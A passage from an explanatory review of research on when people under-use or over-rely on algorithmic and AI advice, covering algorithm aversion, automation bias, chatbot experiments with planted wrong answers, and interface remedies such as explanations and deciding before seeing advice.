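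People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions, and betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average instead of $1.38.

The pattern also appeared in a task where the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among people who had seen the model do better, the drop was not statistically significant in an experiment with 410 participants, but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036.

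In the admissions experiment, people without practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes, however, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this difference to a driver who dismisses her own bad detour but stops using a navigation system that suggests one.

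Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. A person choosing between two forecasters, however, needs to know which one has the smaller error, and the model was off by about 4 places on average, compared with about 8 for people.

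Participants also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That may be a good reason to keep a human forecaster for years, but it was barely relevant to the ten paid predictions, because participants received no feedback while making them.

### The same number with a different label

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design and measured the weight of advice. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true because the estimate, which was one pound off, was an average of earlier participants' guesses.

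| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "people" | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how someone will like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, they expected people to give the algorithm less weight than other people.

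People can prefer algorithms to other advisers and still rely on them too little. In another experiment, some participants received the guess of one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. The first group gave the person's guess a weight of 0.24, and the second gave the algorithm's estimate 0.34. The researchers estimated that the best weights would have been about 0.5 for one stranger's guess and 1 for the average of 314. Although participants gave the algorithm more weight than the stranger, they underweighted it by more.

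### Seen errors and the pull of one's own opinion

The two sets of experiments had consistent results where their conditions matched. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was, and neither did the control groups in the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues point out that those control groups either preferred the model or had no preference.

The experiments also differed in whether the alternative to the model was a person's own estimate or someone else's. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without any feedback. In one group, 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate. In the other, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. The 22-percentage-point gap therefore seems to reflect people's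 confidence in themselves more than distrust of the model.

However, attachment to one's own judgement does not explain why people lose trust in an algorithm after it makes errors. In one of the 2015 experiments, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose the model's. An engineer who has spent 20 years in a control room and remembers the forecasting program's worst error has both reasons to reject its advice.

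Professional experience can strengthen this resistance. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts about business and world politics. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label. When the advice was labelled "algorithm", their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they had discounted mostly good advice. Three forecasts are too few to say much about the professionals' skill, and the two groups differed in many ways besides expertise.

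### Tasks that seem objective

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. In their short account, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that people expect algorithms to do badly at tasks where humans use intuition or emotion. They think people underrate what algorithms can do in such tasks.

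The way a task is described also affects how objective it seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for the same algorithmic dating advice. One simply mentioned the service, while the other claimed that studies had shown objective, quantifiable data to be the best way to choose a partner. People were more likely to click on the second. Clicks show interest in the advice, but not whether anyone followed it or found a better partner.

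This seems to conflict with Logg's dating experiment, in which people favoured the algorithm, perhaps because they were predicting a stranger's tastes. According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves. That idea still needs to be tested directly.

### Capability and personal treatment

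The broadest attempt to reconcile these results is *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), which combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. In its framework, people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer humans.

The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's d, where a positive value means that people prefer AI. When both conditions held, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. These are moderate preferences, and many people in each group felt the opposite.

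MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people see themselves as unique and doubt that AI can understand their circumstances.

The supplement to the analysis splits the results further. After the removal of eight outliers, they were:

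| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

The ranges in brackets are 80% prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new setting would probably fall. Three of the four include zero, so even if a task meets both of the framework's conditions, a particular group of users may still prefer a human. The most consistent result is resistance to a capable AI where people want personal treatment, though it comes from only 14 samples.

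Qin and colleagues also had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each task was. They paired the two ratings with each other and each rating with one of the framework's own conditions, but none of the three pairings significantly predicted a preference for AI. This is some evidence against explaining preferences by how logical or emotional a task seems, a distinction close to Castelo's. A task can be highly emotional without requiring anyone to know the person concerned.

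### Is aversion fading?

Qin's analysis includes no articles from after 2022, so it mostly describes how people felt before chatbots became common. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) examined two decades of consumers' responses to AI, using 440 results from 76,142 participants. The average effect size (d) was −0.21, a mild preference for humans. Aversion to AI shrank over time, especially in judgements of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

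Average resistance to AI across studies depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. Zehnle and colleagues found stronger resistance in transport and public safety than in business and management, so experiments on self-driving cars would make the public look more hostile to AI than experiments on office software would.

The two analyses differ on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people liked physical robots more than software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The analyses pooled different experiments, and a robot that carries plates in a restaurant may have little in common with one that drives a car. A transport authority cannot predict from either result how passengers will react to a particular driverless bus.

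Some of the aversion also comes from how researchers study it. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic experiments. In Qin's analysis, the preference for AI was stronger when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both.

### What people say they prefer

Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A passenger may tell a researcher that software should plan bus routes and still complain when it moves her stop. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people's self-reported reliance matches their actions only moderately.

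People sometimes claim to like AI more than they do, but imagined situations may also make them seem more hostile to it than they are, since experiments that resemble real life find less aversion. In a 2006 experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Real patients would also know something about the doctor, the hospital and the computer's record.

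Asking people where they want AI can reveal whether they would accept a system and what they value, such as having someone listen to them, but not whether they would follow its advice on a particular day or be right to do so. Someone who opposes AI in job interviews may think it would choose the wrong people, or that it would choose well but find its use disrespectful. Better accuracy figures would address only the first objection.

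### When the task only seems suitable

People can overestimate or underestimate how well an algorithm suits a task. In the 2015 admissions experiments, they distrusted a better algorithm. Participants thought that people were better than the model at treating each student as an individual, noticing exceptions and finding underappreciated candidates, all qualities one would look for in a task that needs personal treatment. Yet the model's predictions were far more closely related to how the students actually did.

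In political forecasting, people can make the opposite error and trust an algorithm without good reason. Logg and colleagues asked participants for the probability that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. Everyone saw the same advice, 12%, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. A government did impose such sanctions on 29 December. Across the experiment's four tasks, members of the public gave more weight to advice with the algorithm label, although the label was not evidence of accuracy.

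The loss of accuracy can be measured with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to the two outcomes and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 2 × (1 − 0.12)² = 1.55. Someone who started at 50% would have scored 0.5 without the advice. If she gave the advice a weight of 0.4, she would have ended at about 35% and scored about 0.85. One surprise doesn't prove that the 12% forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability do sometimes happen. But a forecast of 50% would have done much better, and the label "algorithm" was not a reason to move away from it.

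Familiarity may partly determine how suitable an algorithm seems. Logg and colleagues suggest that people accept computerised weather forecasts because they have used them for decades, while fashion advice from an algorithm still feels strange. Weather forecasts have also built up a long record of accuracy over that time. A new tool for predicting the effects of a tax may look just as technical but have no such record.

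Sunstein and Gaffe add that rejecting an algorithm is clearly a mistake only if it is known to do better than people and there is no special reason to prefer a person in that case. If nobody has compared them, caution may be sensible, and if people do better, rejecting the algorithm is usually right. Some people also want to keep control for its own sake. A driver who ignores the navigation system because she enjoys finding her own way loses a few minutes, which is her choice to make, but a grid operator who ignores a sound warning to keep control may leave other people without power.

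### Getting people to use a better algorithm

Letting people modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which reports three studies where people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with money at stake.

A limit on the changes also limits the harm they can do. If nobody can move a forecast by more than c, the average error can grow by at most c:

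average error after changes ≤ average error of the algorithm + c

In the paid round of the 2015 admissions experiment, the model's predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and participants' own predictions were off by about 27. If participants could change the model's predictions by at most 4 percentiles, even the worst possible changes would have raised its average error to only about 26, still slightly below theirs. Even if such changes add no information, being allowed to make them leads people who would have rejected the model to use it. However, the limit can also block useful corrections. An operator who knows that a steelworks will close tomorrow may need to change the forecast by far more than the limit allows.

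*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The remedies had a modest average effect size of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55. The researchers see promise in telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or in describing the task in more objective terms.

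Both of these methods could persuade people to follow a bad algorithm as easily as a good one. The person in the earlier example is right in 70 of 100 cases and can't tell good advice from bad. If the algorithm is right in 80, persuading her to follow it in 60% of disagreements instead of 40% raises her expected score from 74 to 76. If the algorithm is right in only 60 and its errors are still independent of hers, the same persuasion lowers her score from 66 to 64. An experiment that measures only how many people accept the advice would show the same increase in both cases.

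## When do people follow wrong advice?

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost money by refusing a model that outperformed them. People also make the opposite mistake and follow software when it is wrong. Researchers first studied this with cockpit warning systems and traced it to automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. The bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. A grid operator makes an error of omission if she overlooks an overheating transformer because no alarm sounded. She makes an error of commission if she opens a breaker on a faulty instruction even though her gauge shows a normal load.

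### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

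Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right, so anyone in doubt could check the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

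The students followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, when the true figure was 94%. Lowering people's opinion of a system may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

The researchers reported in their published abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. But in Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct and about 6 fewer when it failed. A designer would need to know which events those were, since 11 late radio calls may matter less than one missed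 engine fire. The participants were students using a simple simulation, not pilots.

### Why a system that rarely fails is hard to watch

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on both kinds of error and argued that attention plays a central part in each. In their account, a person with several things to do at once attends to whatever seems most urgent. For example, a control room operator can't watch every reading, so she checks a monitoring program less often if it has worked all month and she has more pressing tasks, such as answering the telephone.

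Usually nothing bad happens when an operator skips checking a program's reading. If the program fails on one reading in 1,000, an operator who skips 100 checks still has about a 90% chance of having missed nothing. Each skipped check makes the next one seem less necessary, while the checks she does make take time and find nothing wrong. She can grow less careful for months before a failure makes anyone notice.

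Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who followed a system's wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicted it, apparently because they had not taken in what they saw. The researchers found that these problems affect experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevents them.

Checking less often can be sensible. If a check costs c in time and attention, the system fails with probability p, and catching a failure saves L, then a check is worthwhile only when

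p × L > c

A more reliable system has a lower p and needs fewer checks. But an operator who has never seen it fail may underestimate p, and the habit of checking less often on quiet days may persist when L is very large.

Making a system more reliable can also improve safety less than engineers expect. Suppose a system fails 6 times in 1,000 readings and its operator misses 10% of the failures, so 0.6 failures per 1,000 readings go unnoticed. If engineers cut the failures to 1 in 1,000, but the operator gets used to a system that works and misses 60% of them, 0.6 per 1,000 still go unnoticed.

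In Skitka's study, students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult. This result fits the attention account less well, because students who had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick should have tracked the target better.

### A chatbot with planted errors

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot gives reasons for its answers, and people choose when to consult it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot that is often wrong. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

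Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants with access to AI could choose whether to open a chat window beside each puzzle, and could question the chatbot or ignore it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, so about half of its answers were wrong. It gave a short explanation with every answer.

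In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

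These scores include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If access to the chatbot didn't affect accuracy on those puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people did consult it (14.3 / 0.528). That is a large effect, but smaller than readers might infer from the 79.8% figure. Many people would have given the planted wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so it is impossible to tell from their data who gave up a right answer and who had a mistake confirmed by the chatbot.

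Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer it when someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer. But that person might have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of the wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

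Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without access. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

### How reliable does the chatbot have to be?

The three scores from the first experiment show when access to such a chatbot raises average accuracy. If it gives the right answer with probability q, people with access do as well as people without it when

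71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

q = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

On these puzzles, access to the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is this low because people solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone, and right advice raised their score by 25 points while wrong advice lowered it by 14.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with a deadline did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%). But they had more trouble finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a deadline solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the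 chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both.

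Applying the same formula to the third experiment gives very different thresholds:

| Group | Alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The motivated group resisted wrong advice better but needed a more reliable chatbot to benefit, because its members were also much better at solving the puzzles alone. When half of the advice was wrong, their accuracy with access was 63.3%, about the same as without it. These thresholds are rough, since the "alone" scores in the third experiment come from one puzzle per person. They also hold only if people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way. A current chatbot without hidden instructions would presumably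 solve such puzzles far more than 53% of the time, so access to it would probably help both groups.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would decline to answer when they were unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people who were free to decline. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their chatbot, which ran on Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time.

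In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with the chatbot declined 3%.

Among people with no money at stake, those without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, ratings were 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the chatbot's wrong answers had only replaced "I don't know", the share of right answers would not have fallen. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

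In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. On average, they would gain money by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Each cell below gives the share of questions that people declined to answer, then the share they got right.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
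|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 17% / 28% | 21% / 33% | 1% / 10% | 2% / 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 32% / 28% | 41% / 27% | 2% / 11% | 8% / 16% |
| Reminder, and AI advice appears automatically | 35% / 27% | 39% / 27% | 1% / 7% | 7% / 14% |

Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate and led them to ask for its advice less often when they had a choice. But the incentives did little to make them more willing to say "I don't know". In the second experiment in the table, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents out of a possible 60, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when AI was available, but none of the three experiments confirmed this.

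Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot was almost always wrong. But participants had little reason to expect this. When the researchers tried the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, every model failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Appropriate reliance depends on what a person could tell at the time, so replacing "I don't know" with the chatbot's plausible answer may have been reasonable for someone used to better chatbots. Giving up an answer one already knew is harder to defend. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

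### Quiz players who resisted wrong advice

The experienced quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7% after they saw the two AI agents' suggestions. When they started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. They also missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one.

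The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show exactly how much more often the players missed help than followed bad advice. The 1.7% is a share of all cases in which the players began with the right answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's 79.8% covers only cases in which people had asked for advice and received a wrong answer, so those figures can't be compared directly either.

In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an agent's suggestion 96.3% of the time. The suggestion was right in 73.4% of these cases, so the players often followed wrong advice, but they seldom had a right answer of their own. Their knowledge protected them mainly when they could recognise a mistake.

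Agreement could also mislead players. When one agent repeated their wrong answer, players missed 64.5% of the chances to correct it. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, players who had started with the right one abandoned it more than 10% of the time. An operator who consults two forecasting programs may also be reassured when the programs agree, but programs trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake.

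The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But skill at quizzes did not predict skill at using AI, and one of the strongest teams relied on the agents too little.

### When an AI system keeps giving the same diagnosis

People can reject an AI system's advice in most individual cases and still pick up its bias. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. They trained one AI system on equal numbers of each disease and another mostly on dengue cases. Each participant saw 60 cases with each system, chosen so that the system was right in exactly half.

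When participants started out wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer in 55% of cases with the balanced system, but only 12% with the system trained mostly on dengue. When they started out right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer more often with the dengue-trained system (75% compared with 58%). They seem to have noticed that it diagnosed dengue too often and to have dismissed much of its good advice along with the bad.

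Yet advice from the dengue-heavy system also doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced one. As they worked through its cases, they became more likely to choose dengue even before seeing the advice. Counting only how often people switch to a system's answer would miss this influence.

The 12% figure is hard to interpret. Von Felten and colleagues had told participants that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe, but dengue was common among the test cases. A participant who reasonably doubted a dengue diagnosis on that basis would often have counted as under-relying. The sample was also small, and the researchers decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plan.

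### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in design explain at least part of the gap between these results:

| Experiments | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Feedback after each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | 6 wrong recommendations and 6 missing announcements in 100 events | Only a score after each practice flight |
| Shaw and Nave | Laboratory and online volunteers | About half the time | One group in the third experiment |
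| Marcoccia and colleagues | Online volunteers | Almost always | None described |
| von Felten and colleagues | Online volunteers | Half the time | None described |
| Gor and colleagues | Experienced quiz players | 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent | Yes |

The quiz players knew the subject and had already committed to an answer, so they had something to compare with the advice. Marcoccia's participants usually didn't, because they were asked about details few people remember, such as what pet a minor character has in an animated film. But expertise doesn't fully explain the difference, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias among experts too. An expert watching six screens may never compare the advice with their own judgment, as the quiz format required players to do.

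The players also learned whether each answer was right, so they could work out which agents to trust on which topics. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback also helps people without special expertise, though it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Someone who asks a chatbot for a legal deadline or a drug's side effects may never learn that the answer was wrong.

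The researchers' choice of errors also affected how hard the errors were to notice. Shaw and Nave planted the mistake that people were most likely to make, and Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions that a chatbot would get wrong and people would find hard. In Gor's tournaments, people and AI had different weaknesses by design, so the players had a better chance of spotting the agents' errors.

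### How often are people misled in ordinary use?

Researchers who plant wrong answers can measure how susceptible people are to them, but not how often people are misled in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the advice is wrong:

share of questions on which people adopt wrong advice = chance that the advice is wrong × chance of consulting it × chance of following it when it is wrong

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people received and followed wrong advice on about 21% of questions (0.5 × 0.53 × 0.80). If the chatbot were wrong on only 2% of questions and people behaved the same way, the share would be 0.8%. People tend to be less watchful when errors are rarer, so they would probably follow more of the wrong answers, but even if they followed every one they received, the share would be only about 1.1%. Even so, a chatbot that answered a million such questions would give 20,000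 wrong answers, and if people followed 80% of those, they would follow 16,000 wrong answers.

The calculation treats errors as evenly spread over all questions, but a chatbot may be wrong most often on obscure topics, where users are least able to notice. To find out how often people are misled, researchers would need to sample real questions, establish the right answers independently and record what people did with the advice.

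## What helps people tell good advice from bad?

Many remedies for over-reliance make people more cautious about all advice, including good advice. In the earlier example of one hundred cases, a warning that leads the person to reject four more pieces of bad advice gives her four more right decisions. If it also leads her to reject four more good corrections, her total does not change. Researchers therefore have to test a remedy on both right and wrong advice to find out whether it improves judgement.

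In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on advice more appropriately when the design made them think before accepting it, or when they could get a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did two common kinds of explanation. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so it is unclear how well these results apply to experienced operators.

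### Explanations

An explanation gives people something to examine besides the answer. If a program recommends opening a breaker because one sensor shows an overload, an operator who knows that the sensor is faulty can reject the advice. In early experiments, people who saw explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the explanations may have helped only by persuading them to follow the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, and that the AI alone would have made better decisions than the people using it.

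Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got AI advice saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

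On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference (88%). The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, they improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may be why the explanations did not mislead them.

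Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze and gave them AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the advice was wrong, that path went through a wall.

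In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line is much easier than searching for a route. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right") did not help, because tracing it took too much work. In a further test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw that version.

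These results fit the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the effort it takes. A good explanation reduces the effort, and higher stakes increase the loss. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If a participant expects the AI to be wrong on a fifth of the mazes, a check that would catch the error is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

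The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake. A chatbot can support a wrong answer with a fluent paragraph that has no visible mistake. A paragraph about why demand will be high tonight also gives a grid operator little to check. But if the program shows the temperature it used beside the weather service's latest figure, the operator can catch a wrong input in seconds.

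### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think about the problem before they accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time.

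In one design, participants made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary ones that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people, and the results for picking the right ingredient were:

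| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed overall accuracy. The table implies that people were less accurate with these designs when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, accuracy on the other three quarters must have been about (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% when the advice appeared immediately, and about 67% with the forcing designs. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals and a loss of about 5 points on the rest nearly cancel out. The designs would be more valuable where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

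Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the results don't show that deciding first is better than waiting. People also rated the systems with forcing designs as more complex. A manager who picks whichever design staff prefer might therefore leave them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Deciding first takes time, and it helps only if people know enough to form a useful opinion. The experienced quiz players described earlier knew enough, and they rarely gave up a right answer. An operator who handles hundreds of routine alarms a night can't write down a judgement on each, but she could do so before a rare and expensive action, such as disconnecting a district.

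### Evidence for and against

Software can help people make decisions without recommending an answer. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person names the options she is considering and the software supplies evidence for and against each. A grid operator could compare the likely effects of opening a breaker, asking a power station to reduce its output, or waiting ten minutes. Because there is no recommendation to accept, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

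Bansal and colleagues had already tested a similar design, which highlighted the evidence for both the AI's preferred answer and the runner-up. In a pilot study, people who saw both were less likely to accept wrong recommendations than people who saw only the case for the preferred answer. But in the main study, people shown both were no more accurate overall, and fewer of them found the explanations useful. Another design, which added the case for the runner-up only when the AI was unsure, made people follow uncertain advice less often, again without a significant gain in accuracy. The explanations may have made people doubt the advice without helping them find the right answer.

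These designs still showed a recommendation, so they did not fully test Miller's proposal. Leaving out the recommendation is a disadvantage when the software combines evidence better than the person does, as simple formulas often do. In the example of one hundred cases, the evidence would have to make up for the ten right answers a person loses by ignoring the algorithm. Miller's proposal seems better suited to decisions that depend on value judgements, where a single recommendation would hide how the software had weighed one goal against another.

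### Interfaces that make advice easier to accept

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a more convenient interface can make people less critical. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyber attacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard of charts, and a third could ask a chatbot that drew on the same analyses.

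| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
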